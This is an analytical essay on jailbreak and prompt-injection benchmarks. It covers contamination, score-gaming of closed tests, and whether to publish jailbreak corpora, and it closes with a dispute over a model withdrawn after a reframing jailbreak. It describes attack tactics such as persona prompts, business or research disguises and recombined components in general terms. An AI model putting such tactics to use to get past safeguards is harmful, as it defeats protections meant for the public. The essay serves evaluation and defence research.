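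The same correction gives an impossible result for the plain prompts. The judge labelled 20.1% of those answers as violating, but a judge that wrongly flags 29.7% of acceptable answers would have flagged at least 29.7% of all answers. Goel and colleagues measured the error rates on disguised prompts, so the judge probably raises fewer false alarms on plain ones. If so, part of the 19.81-point fall came from the change in the judge's error rate and not from the systems. Alternatively, the 921 items may have been a poor match for the answers in the full test.

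Someone with the answers could settle this by having people relabel a sample. Outsiders can only calculate from the error rates, which they have because Goel and colleagues published them. Maple and colleagues later said they withheld results because the judge's accuracy varied with the type of attack. That problem would be very hard to detect from grades alone.

### Other closed tests

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, regularly runs closed tests on the newest ones. By December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covered 78 model releases and 17 tests. The company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the tracker reports a 1.4% chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons, and a 2.9% chance for biological weapons.

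The attacks come from public contests with cash prizes, which have produced 8.5 million conversations since September 2024. Gray Swan reports that about 4,500 people in its November 2026 contest sent 5.7 million messages and broke the models' safeguards 157,308 times. By comparison, the Italian dialogue dataset described earlier has 185 successes, and JailbreakDB does not record outcomes.

The contest total probably overstates the variety of the attacks. Only 1,179 participants succeeded, averaging 133 successes each, and many of these may repeat the same idea. The contests cover prompt injection as well as jailbreaks. Even so, the conversations record what people tried against current models and whether it worked, the information that public datasets most lack.

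The Prompt Injection Test, or PINT, is a closed test for detectors. Lakera, which sells a detector, launched it in 2024 with 3,007 English inputs, including jailbreaks, other prompt injections, hard negatives, ordinary chat messages and long documents. The testing code is public, but Lakera withholds the inputs to stop people from training on them. Researchers who need the inputs can request access.

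Lakera promises never to train its own detector directly on the test inputs, but some of those inputs come from its private database of attacks. If Lakera trains the detector on other entries in that database, the detector's training data will resemble the test inputs more closely than its competitors' training data does. Outsiders would need both the test and the training data to find out how much this affects the results.

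Developers' internal tests are closed only to outsiders. OpenAI's staff can read the failures behind the refusal rates in the GPT-6 Astra system card and decide which ones to use for training. Everyone else sees only the rates and has to trust the company's choice of prompts and its judge.

A classified US benchmark introduced in 2026 measures what models can do in cyber operations, not how well they resist jailbreaks, so its secrecy has little bearing on the shortage of jailbreak data.

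### Who receives private feedback

Companies that own the tested models get the most help. MLCommons described its attacks to them, and some can buy more help. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers' safety teams a continuous stream of attack findings for designing guardrails and training models further. Gray Swan can do this and still keep test items out of training data only if it separates the attacks it supplies to customers from those it uses in its tests. Otherwise, its customers would have an advantage on the tracker.

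Vendors that sell only guard models have no equivalent source. AILuminate tests complete chat systems, so a guard model on its own gets neither a grade nor a private description of the attacks. PINT tests detectors, but a vendor that wants an official score has to get it from a competitor.

Academics can request the AILuminate practice prompts and the PINT inputs. For the jailbreak test, Goel and colleagues said only that they were exploring controlled access for researchers. Anyone, including academics and developers' employees, can join the MLCommons working groups that develop the tests. Staff of Google DeepMind, Amazon and NVIDIA co-wrote the jailbreak paper with university researchers. Members may not get access to the attacks, but they probably know more about the test than an outside guard builder can.

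Under AILuminate's rules, a tested model with new standing instructions counts as an untested system, so a company that builds a product on someone else's model can't present the model's grade as the product's. Any private feedback goes to the model's owner, who may not know how the product works or which attacks matter for it.

### Whether defenders are entitled to more

The testers can reply that a test is not meant to be training data. Their job is to measure systems, and a developer that wants examples can pay for them, as MLCommons did.

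This is a good answer for the official prompts, because training on them would spoil the test. They are also fairly easy to replace. If Toloka could produce 12,000 in six weeks, a guard-model company or a public funder could commission a similar number of plain and lightly disguised requests without using any of the test's prompts.

Replacing the attacks from large contests would be much harder. Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes, and thousands of people have looked for weaknesses in models that are still in use. An academic group could generate millions of prompts for less money, but generating prompts does not produce new tactics. A company that has paid to collect such attacks has no obligation to give them away, but most defenders cannot realistically collect their own.

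The testers' reply also doesn't apply to everything they withhold. MLCommons trained its judges on labelled answers to practice prompts, so releasing those answers would not reveal any official prompt. Releasing them would help developers imitate the judges, and a guard trained on the same data might share some of the judges' mistakes and score too well. But people labelled the answers, so the guard would mainly learn the safety standard that the test is supposed to encourage. Whether the gain would outweigh the damage to the test depends on how similar the mistakes are, which MLCommons could measure privately before deciding.

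Naming the tactics in the jailbreak draft would have had a clearer drawback. Developers could have trained against those 20 or so tactics and neglected others, making their systems look safer than they were. But the attacks were already in published papers, and a system that resisted all of them would have been a real improvement on the 39 systems tested. Testers would then have needed new tactics to measure resistance to unfamiliar attacks, but they would have needed them eventually anyway.

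MLCommons owns the AILuminate prompts and has reserved the right to publish them under a public licence, so the contracts do not prevent it from releasing official prompts that it replaces with prompts from its reserve.

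## What happens when test prompts are public

Testers who keep their prompts secret expect that a published test will eventually overstate how safe a system is. This is reasonable, but the size of the effect is hard to measure. The two most dramatic results for guard models, a 57-point fall in accuracy and a fall from a perfect score to zero, could both have causes other than the prompts being public.

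### Contamination and tuning

Contamination often happens by accident. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers to a web-search test leaked online through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. In some cases the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. Jailbreak tests have no answers to look up, but their prompts can spread in the same ways and end up in training data.

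Guard builders also deliberately train on public attacks. The *GuardNet* team trained one version of its guard on jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues had gathered from online communities. Young took hundreds of test prompts from the same collection. Neither did anything wrong, but testing that guard on Young's prompts would have produced contaminated results.

A developer can also tune a system towards a test without training on its items, by repeatedly scoring several versions and keeping the best one. Some of the improvement will be real, and some will be luck or will apply only to that test. On its own 50-item test, the final *GuardNet* system had an F1 score of about 0.77 at the usual threshold of 0.5. The team tried other thresholds on the same items and reached 0.92 at 0.65, though it warns against choosing a threshold on the final test set. On JBB-Behaviors, a public set of 200 plain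 requests, the system's best score was 0.714.

Researchers look for contamination and tuning by measuring the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on published prompts minus accuracy on new ones. Both widen the gap, but it also widens if the new prompts are harder than the published ones.

### Young's comparison of ten guard models

Young tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,445 prompts each. Of these, 1,300 came from public sources: the JailbreakBench test, two jailbreak collections and a set of ordinary conversations. He wrote the other 145 for the study, and most of these present a harmful request as routine business, academic research or customer service.

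Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, did best on the public prompts, with 91.0% accuracy, but classified only 33.8% of the new ones correctly, the largest gap at 57.2 percentage points. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, from IBM, had the smallest gap, 6.5 points, with 56.2% on the public prompts and 49.7% on the new ones. Young suggests that contamination or overfitting to public tests may explain the large gaps, but says he cannot prove contamination.

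The public and new sets also differ in their share of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless (38%), compared with 10 of the 145 new ones (7%). (The rows of the paper's dataset table add up to 600 harmless public prompts, but the paper's totals and accuracy figures fit 500.) A guard that allowed every prompt would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of nearly 32 points, even if it had memorised nothing.

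Comparing only the harmful prompts removes this problem. Young does not report these figures separately for the two sets, but his overall results limit them to narrow ranges. The only unknown is how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guard got right, so the last column gives ranges.

| Guard model | Reported gap, all prompts | Public harmful prompts caught | New harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
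| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 points | about 84% | 37–44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 points | about 33% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 points | about 22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 points | about 50% | 46–53% |

The mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains almost all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's gap. The model allowed nearly everything, so it did better on the set with more harmless prompts. The mix also explains most of ShieldGemma-9B's gap, but very little of the gaps for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, which both caught far fewer of the new attacks.

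Those attacks may simply have been harder. Across all the guards, Young found error rates of 96.8% on requests framed as corporate business and 76.6% on those framed as research, compared with 9% to 28%, depending on the category, on JailbreakBench's plain harmful requests. He wrote the new prompts himself and acknowledges that he may have favoured styles he expected to succeed.

Jailbreak prompts can also remain hard to classify after they are published. The guards misclassified 57% of the prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection, which had been public since 2023. Persona jailbreaks, the best-known public type, were among the most common types of prompt that defeated at least seven of the ten guards.

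Some of the errors on new prompts depend on disputable labels. In one of Young's examples of an attack, a customer who missed a return deadline after a death in the family asks for a refund. In another, a user asks which household chemicals should never be mixed. Allowing either request is arguably correct. The annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89), but the developers had not trained the guards to use the annotators' definition of harm.

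The accuracy figures also depend partly on the format of the guards' output. Young reports that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B correctly flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and let only 12.5% through. For the remaining 38% or so, the guard presumably produced output that his software could not read as a verdict. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it.

Young recommends generalisation ability, rather than overall accuracy, as the main measure of a guard. But a guard that guessed at random would be right half the time on both the public and the new prompts, and so have no gap between them. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was not much better than chance, catching half of the harmful prompts and misclassifying about a third of the harmless ones. It would still be a better choice than Qwen3Guard for a buyer who expects attacks like the new ones, but accuracy on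 new prompts, reported separately for harmful and harmless ones, is enough to show this without measuring the gap.

Qwen3Guard's large drop on new attacks may therefore have occurred because it trained on the public prompts or close copies, or because it learned their tactics and failed to recognise unfamiliar ones. In another experiment, Young repeated the tests with seven different sets of instructions to the guard, and Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point. He takes this as a sign that it had learned general ideas about safety. The result fits poorly with simple memorisation but doesn't rule it out, since the prompts stayed the same.

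### GuardNet's fall from 1.000 to 0.000

*GuardNet* presents the collapse of the detector protectai-v2 as evidence of memorisation. But the detector's makers could not have copied the test on which it scored perfectly, because the *GuardNet* team had a language model write the 50 items and did not publish them. The team says the set overlaps with public data because the language model may have reproduced well-known attack patterns. A detector could therefore score well by recognising common types of attack, as its makers intended.

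protectai-v2 scored zero on JBB-Behaviors, which *GuardNet* describes as unseen, although it has been public since 2024. At the threshold used, the detector flagged one of the 100 harmless requests and none of the 100 harmful ones, probably because these plain requests lack the disguises that a prompt-injection detector is designed to catch.

The other results support this reading. A detector trained to recognise jailbreaks caught only 8% of the harmful requests. Two general language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, caught 87% and 91%, probably because they could judge the topic of a request and did not depend on signs of a disguise.

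The zero is also inconsistent with the paper's description of its method. *GuardNet* says it reports each detector's best F1 score over all thresholds. But a detector can always flag everything, which on this test gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of:

2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.667

No detector's best score can be lower than that, so the zero must come from a fixed threshold. The final *GuardNet* system scored 0.714, which is only slightly better than flagging everything, and it flagged about half of the harmless requests to reach that score.

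To show that protectai-v2 had memorised its training data, the team would have needed to test it on new prompt injections of the same kinds as the old ones, mixed with harmless prompts. The published result mainly shows that a prompt-injection detector is the wrong tool for blocking plain harmful requests.

### How to isolate contamination

In a better experiment, testers would divide one pool of prompts at random, publish half and keep the other half secret. Both halves would come from the same writers, following the same instructions, and would have similar mixes of tactics, types of harm and harmless requests. Any difference in difficulty would be due to chance, and its likely size would be easy to calculate.

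Evaluators who publish half of a test set and keep the other half secret should also test guards from before and after publication. Suppose an older guard catches 80% of the attacks in the published half and 79% in the secret half, while a newer one catches 95% and 85%. The six-point rise on the secret half is real progress. The published half rose by 15 points, and the extra nine points are the effect of publication.

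This effect would still combine contamination with tuning. To separate them, a developer could train two copies of the same guard and add the published prompts to only one copy's training data. If that copy beats the other on the published half but not on the secret half, it has memorised the prompts. If it beats the other by the same margin on both halves, the prompts were useful training data.

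Some existing tests come close to the first part of this design. Scale AI's FORTRESS, a test of dangerous requests related to national security and public safety, has more than 1,010 attack prompts written by experts. Of these, 500 are public, and Scale AI keeps the rest private to prevent contamination. Every attack has a matching harmless prompt. Separate scores on the public and private parts would give a much cleaner gap than Young's if the company divided the prompts at random. With about 500 attacks in each part and a catch rate near 90%, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be about 3.7 points, which is small enough to detect a large gap but not one of two points.

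MLCommons could make the same comparison for AILuminate, since it drew the practice and official sets at random from one pool.

*When Benchmarks Lie* made a more controlled comparison using leave-one-out tests. According to *GuardNet*, these tests showed that evaluating classifiers on datasets that had contributed to their training overstated performance by up to 8.4 AUROC points. AUROC points are not equivalent to accuracy points, and the study measured familiarity with a dataset's style as well as with particular prompts. Still, the result suggests that familiarity can have a real effect, though one much smaller than 57 points.

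### Closed tests wear out too

Keeping the prompts secret prevents most contamination, but a developer can still tune a system using the scores. Suppose a developer submits 100 versions of a guard to a secret test of 1,000 attacks. Each version would catch 90% of such attacks in the long run, and the versions make unrelated mistakes. The best of them will score about 92.4% by luck alone. A developer who keeps that version will report an improvement, but it will still catch only about 90% of new attacks.

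Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt examined this problem in *The Ladder* (2015), a paper on machine-learning competitions. Without reading any prompts, a competitor can submit sets of random guesses, see which sets beat chance, and combine them by majority vote. On a secret test with 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts, a competitor who reverses every set that scores below 50% would score about 60% by combining 100 sets and about 69% by combining 400. The combined system would still be right only half the time on new prompts.

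Their remedy, also called the Ladder, reveals a new score only if a submission beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, the competitor sees the old score again and learns almost nothing from small, lucky gains. Blum and Hardt proved that the best score shown then stays close to the true one, even if the competitor adapts every submission to the earlier results. For *k* submissions and *n* test items, the error is at most a constant times:

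[log(*kn*) / *n*]^(1/3)

With 12,000 items, this expression is about 0.105 for 100 submissions and 0.116 for 10,000, so it rises only slightly with a hundred times as many submissions. But an error of ten percentage points, before multiplying by the constant, is a weak guarantee for a jailbreak test, where strong systems may differ by one or two points. The guarantee covers the worst case, and ordinary developers will usually cause much less error.

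Testers can apply the same principle without the Ladder by limiting the number of submissions, reporting coarse grades and replacing prompts regularly. MLCommons can replace AILuminate's prompts with ones it holds in reserve. If a closed set stays fixed for years, as PINT's might, it leaks a little more information each time a vendor receives a score and changes its detector in response.

### Tests that can be regenerated

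Testers can also plan to replace the whole test. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated way to do this. The researchers created a large pool of disguised prompts by applying published attack methods to 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, using four small open-weight models as targets. They then ran the prompts on all four models and selected 500 that had succeeded against the most models.

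On ten other models, 81.8% of attempts with the selected prompts succeeded, compared with 53.1% for 500 prompts chosen at random from the same pool. The plain HarmBench requests succeeded 18.4% of the time.

A high success rate can make a test less useful, because when most prompts break most models, the scores are close together and the models are harder to tell apart. The 500 most successful prompts also covered only 77.5% of the original requests. Taking the best prompts for each request in turn covered all the requests and distinguished more pairs of models, with a success rate of 73.3%.

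Zhang and colleagues built a second test that shared no prompts with the first, to check whether a replacement would give similar results. The ten models ranked in nearly the same order on both tests, with the order differing for about four of the 45 pairs. Testers could therefore publish an old test, giving defenders new training examples, and continue with a new one.

The second edition, however, used the same 200 requests and attack methods as the first, so a developer who trained on the first would already know the tactics in the second. Testers would also have to add new attack methods, which Zhang and colleagues showed is easy and makes the test more effective. They did not directly measure how much protection a new edition gives by training a model on one edition and testing it on the next. Their test also has no harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would rank first.

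Real users are another source of new prompts. In December 2026 Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, published a safety ranking based on 735 dangerous requests from its 180,000 user conversations. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that Arena ran each request five times on 15 open-weight models, working as agents in an isolated environment. On average the models complied in about 15% of runs, and complied at least once in five runs for 28.8% of requests. Arena can repeat the test with later conversations, which will reflect what people are asking for at the time. Few other testers have a similar supply of conversations, and tests like this mainly cover dangerous requests and don't systematically cover jailbreak tactics.

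### Measuring the attacker's cost

Testers can also measure how much work it takes to break a model, rather than rely on a fixed list of prompts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains how FAR.AI did this in July for four leading models. Its testers broke known jailbreaks into components and built a tool that recombines those components automatically. They ran several hundred thousand prompts and looked for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks. They then estimated how much an attacker using the tool would have to spend to find one.

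If trying one combination on a model costs *c* dollars, and a share *q* of combinations are universal jailbreaks, an attacker who tries combinations at random will spend an average of *c*/*q* dollars to find the first. At 30 cents per combination, with one in 1,000 succeeding, that would be $300. If the testers find no universal jailbreak, they can only give a minimum cost, which depends on how many combinations they tried.

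| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains; $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

Training a model to refuse particular prompts would not help a developer much on this measure, because the tool can produce so many other combinations. The measure also accounts for repeated attempts, unlike a success rate per prompt.

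Developers can still prepare for the jailbreak components. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard that lists the attacks a leading model should withstand, all of which have known defences. A developer that trains against those attacks will raise its score and make its model safer against anyone who uses them. This matters because some of the successful jailbreaks used components that a person could find online in about fifteen minutes. But the higher score would be little evidence of how the model handles tactics missing from the tool. FAR.AI withheld some attacks and plans to update the leaderboard as attacks change.

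The dollar figures apply only to a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's tool. For some models, expert testers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The figures would also fall if queries became cheaper, even if the model's defences stayed the same, so comparing models tested at the same time is more reliable than comparing results from different years.

### Why public tests remain in use

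Despite these alternatives, new rankings still rely heavily on published prompts. The four public tests in the Artificial Analysis Safety Index of December 2026 are FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones.

A month earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) was more cautious with its Decision Index, which ranks models on classification and similar tasks. It raised the index's share of private data from 25% to 45%, partly to guard against gaming. It also dropped WildGuardTest, a public safety test, because so many models scored near the top. Those high scores may reflect better models, contamination or tuning, and the scores alone cannot show which. Guards trained on the WildGuard collection, such as GLiGuard, have probably learned its style even if they have never seen the test items.

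Public tests partly make up for this because outsiders can read the prompts, dispute the labels and repeat the test. The faults in Young's comparison are visible because he published example prompts and detailed results. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that a claim about a model's safety is only as sound as the evaluation behind it, and outsiders cannot check a closed evaluation.

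A low score on a public test also remains informative. Contamination cannot explain why a model fails on prompts that its developer could have read and trained against, though the labels or the judge may still be wrong. Small differences between models near the top of a public ranking may mean very little.

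## What publication gives to attackers and to defenders

Outsiders can check a public test because they can read its prompts, but attackers can read them too. The same is true of any published jailbreak corpus, so whether to release one depends on whether defenders or attackers would gain more from it.

### What each side gains

A released corpus saves attackers from having to search for prompts that work. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 known prompts still work on a particular chatbot. An attacker who tries them in random order will go through about 90 failures, on average, before the first success. If each failure carries a 2% chance that the company notices and closes the account, the chance that the account is still open after 90 failures is about 16%. Labels that identify a working prompt remove most of that risk.

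*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how many queries a published prompt saves an attacker. One automated attack, which wrote its own prompts, used an average of 30 queries against GPT-3.5 and succeeded on 71% of harmful requests. Another, which started from a prompt that people had already tuned by hand, used three queries and succeeded on 93%. The three queries don't include those used to tune the prompt, but an attacker who downloads the finished prompt doesn't need to run those.

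More skilled attackers gain from learning which tactics work, because they can reword and combine them. They can also use a corpus to train a model that writes new attacks, or generate many variants of a single working jailbreak, as Peng and colleagues did for defence.

Defenders can use the corpus as training data. Researchers can use it to compare two defences on the same prompts, and anyone can use it to test a developer's claim that a new model resists known attacks. For example, when Chao and colleagues reran one well-known attack, it succeeded somewhat less often than earlier papers had reported. They attributed the difference mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. Nobody else could have checked that explanation if they had kept their prompts and answers private.

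### The case for release

Chao and colleagues created *JailbreakBench* because, they wrote, many jailbreak studies were impossible to reproduce. Researchers had withheld their prompts, used private code or relied on commercial models that kept changing. Websites where users had shared jailbreaks were also going offline. The criticism was slightly too broad, since HarmBench had released its prompts in February 2024, as Chao and colleagues acknowledged in a later version of the paper.

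Chao and colleagues responded by creating a public repository. Each record contains the prompt, the model's answer, the judge's verdict and the number of queries the attack used. The repository opened with prompts from four attack methods, and other researchers can submit more. Before publishing, Chao and colleagues showed their prompts and results to leading AI companies. They also gave three reasons why they thought release would do more good than harm.

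One argument for publication was that the code for most attacks was already public, so malicious users could make their own prompts. But making them can take a lot of computation. One of the attacks in the repository used an average of 256,000 queries to a downloadable model, whereas copying a finished prompt requires none.

They also argued that search engines could supply most of the information their 100 harmful requests asked for. That argument was reasonable for those requests and the models of 2024. However, an attacker can reuse many disguises with other requests, and a model that can find unknown software flaws can provide information that no search engine can.

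Their remaining reason was that developers can train models on the released prompts. The evidence is best for guard models. *JailbreaksOverTime* built its dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from public material, including archived copies of a defunct jailbreak-sharing site. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A detector retrained every week on its own labels for new prompts missed only 0.3%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and needed human labels only for the first month.

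That result also limits the case for release. The weekly method needs a steady supply of users' prompts, which a company with a chatbot already has. The detector that was never updated still caught more than 94% of jailbreaks after nine months. The method also depends on attacks changing gradually, and the researchers say it fails against completely new ones.

The most persuasive argument for release is that keeping a tactic out of public datasets when attackers and large developers already know it mainly disadvantages smaller defenders and independent researchers. Attackers share prompts with each other, and large developers see attacks on their own products. The argument is much weaker for a jailbreak that only one research team has found.

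### The case against release

Attackers can use a published jailbreak before the developer has a fix, as Goel and colleagues warned. *JailbreaksOverTime* points out that retraining a leading model is so expensive that its safety training often lags months behind the latest jailbreaks. A separate guard model can be ready much sooner, so how long the system stays exposed depends partly on whether the developer uses one.

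A published jailbreak may work indefinitely against an open-weight model, because nobody can patch the copies people have already downloaded. Chao and colleagues tested the most popular template from a jailbreak-sharing site. It succeeded on 90% of requests with Vicuna, an open-weight model, and on none with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, probably because OpenAI had patched them against it. It also failed on every request with Llama 2, another open-weight model, but Llama 2 refused more than 60% of harmless requests too, so some of its resistance was probably excessive caution.

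Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can retrain it to stop refusing, and then has little need for jailbreaks. Among users of open-weight models, publishing jailbreak data therefore mostly exposes companies that offer the public a product built on one. But the supplier of their guard model may also learn what to block from the same data.

### How long published jailbreaks keep working

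No published study appears to follow jailbreaks on today's leading models from the day they are published until they stop working, and no one seems to have measured how long developers usually take to block one. The available evidence dates from 2023 and 2024 and concerns models now far behind the frontier.

Shen and colleagues found five prompts that succeeded at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The earliest had been online for more than 240 days, but the researchers ran their main tests on fixed versions of the models from March 2023, so the results don't show that it worked on the live product for that long. They also found that larger groups of similar prompts circulated for 208 days on average and small ones for 42, though people may keep sharing a prompt after it stops working.

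*JailbreakRadar* (2024) repeated its attacks every two weeks, which came closer to measuring how long attacks keep working. On GPT-3.5, all but one attack became less effective over time, while results on GPT-4 were more stable. OpenAI often changed its models' safety training without announcing it, so the researchers could not match a decline to a particular fix.

Blocking one prompt may also leave similar prompts working. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) compared successive versions of a famous persona prompt. The older versions succeeded less often, which the researchers attributed to OpenAI blocking them, but the newest succeeded in all 200 attempts.

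Developers could supply much of the missing evidence without revealing any prompts, by publishing when they received each report and when they fixed the problem. Shen and colleagues notified four model developers and a prompt-sharing site of their findings. Only the developer of Vicuna had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted their paper.

### How often jailbreaks work on other models

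Researchers have measured the transfer of jailbreaks more often than their lifetimes. Transfer is how often a jailbreak made for one model works on another, and the results vary widely. Chao and colleagues took prompts that an automated attack had produced on Vicuna and tried them on two commercial models. The prompts succeeded on 47% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 4% with GPT-4. In the comparison by Xu, Hu and colleagues, the attack that transferred best succeeded about 43% of the time on average.

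Shen and colleagues reported much higher figures, with the best prompts written for ChatGPT succeeding 91% to 97% of the time on four other models. But those models already answered 48% to 86% of the same questions without a jailbreak, which means much of this success was not due to transfer.

Whether a jailbreak transfers from one model to another depends partly on how similar the models are. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested a fixed set of jailbreaks on 20 open-weight models, comparing every pair in both directions. When two models represented ordinary prompts in similar ways internally, jailbreaks never transferred poorly between them. Some dissimilar models also shared weaknesses. The study of separate training runs found that even models trained on identical data can differ, so a published jailbreak is worth trying on other models but may not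 work on them.

Contest data can exaggerate how well attacks transfer between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) warns that entrants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. In that contest, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so entrants were not running out of ways to succeed. If jailbreaks are as plentiful as these attacks, withholding a few will not stop a persistent attacker from finding others.

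Defenders may also be able to use transfer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) notes that attackers can develop prompts on open models and use them against closed ones. It then investigates whether small models vulnerable to the same jailbreaks as a larger model could help protect it.

### Whether the experience of software security carries over

Researchers who find a software flaw usually publish it after giving the supplier time to fix it. Many security experts believe this helps defenders more than attackers, and people who favour releasing jailbreaks often cite this experience with software security.

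*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why publishing flaws works for software. Patches are often easy to write and fully remove the flaw, and automatic updates can deliver them to users. Attackers would also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so they gain less from its publication. The table applies these considerations to jailbreaks.

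| Question | Software flaw | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Jailbreak of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often | Often for common tactics, less often for jailbreaks that take experts months | Often, since they can test in private without limit |
| Does a good fix exist? | Usually | A partial one, which may block more harmless requests | Not for copies already released, except an added guard |
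| How does the fix reach users? | Through updates, sometimes slowly | Immediately, through the developer's servers | Each company running the model has to install it |

The developer of a hosted model can protect every user from a jailbreak at once, which is an advantage over software flaws. But while a programmer can often correct the faulty line of code, retraining a guard changes its scores for many prompts and may not stop a reworded attack. Anthropic likewise notes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

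The difference is one of degree, because software fixes are often slow or incomplete too. *Aftershock* (2026) measured how long Linux kernel fixes took to reach Android, which is built on that kernel. The median delay was 21.5 days for Android's monthly kernel branches and 181 days for releases on Google's Pixel phones, although the Pixel figure covers only eight cases. *P2Patch* (2026) tested patches written by automated repair tools and found that many had passed their own checks but still left other ways to trigger the same flaw.

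An open-weight model is closer to another of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Owners had no simple and complete fix short of replacing the lock system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will often do more harm than good for security. Their main reason is that uses such as imitating a person's voice exploit social habits, like trusting a familiar voice, that are hard to change. This reason does not apply directly to jailbreaks, which exploit a weakness in the AI system itself that its developer may be able to reduce.

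They also argue that publication matters most to people who can use a finding but could not have made it themselves. Among attackers, these are mainly people who can copy a prompt but not invent one. Among defenders, they are guard builders and academics, since large companies are the most likely to find the same thing on their own. Publication therefore increases the number of capable attackers that large developers face, while giving those developers less new information than it gives smaller defenders.

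Researchers sometimes justify publishing by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and suggest considering what would happen if everyone in the field made the same choice. Their objection applies fully to a team with a new universal jailbreak, but only partly to Chao and colleagues, because much of what they released was already public.

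### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026, a jailbreak report that few people had read led to the withdrawal of one of the world's most capable models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found that Fable 5 refused to look for security flaws in code but did much the same work when they presented it as an ordinary programming task. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Amazon also called government officials on the evening of 11 June.

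The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That evening the government issued an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order gave no specific details and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It described the findings as a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously, and that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix it or pause access.

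Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. Moussouris, who said Anthropic was not paying her, considered the model's behaviour normal and valuable for people defending software. Kahn (2026) reports in *'Fix this code'* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the order. The signatories said other models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi, could review code in a similar way.

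The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report, and many weaker models had found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight of the other models Anthropic named could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model.

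If those results are right, Amazon's report did not show Fable 5 doing anything that only Fable 5 could do. The results do not rule out that the technique could have unlocked more. According to Moussouris, quoted in Willison (2026), the test used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws that the researchers had planted. If these flaws were easy to find, strong and weak models would all find them, and the test could not distinguish them. An official told Axios that the government was concerned about Mythos because it exceeded a level that other models had not reached. Testing that concern would have required code with flaws that weaker models miss.

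Public evidence could have settled the narrower dispute within days. Amazon's researchers had run the same tests on an Opus model, so their report already contained at least one comparison with a weaker model. Publishing the test code and Fable 5's answers would have let anyone repeat the comparison on other models. Amazon could have done this without publishing the jailbreak, since the other models reportedly did not need one. Outsiders could also have judged whether the flaws were "minor" and examined the exploit demonstration, which Anthropic's first statement did not mention.

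Other parts of the dispute depended on different evidence. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* relays a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected a China-linked group of having already used the jailbreak, but the basis for that suspicion was unclear. Anthropic was keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so it could have looked for such use, although an attacker's requests might have closely resembled ordinary programming.

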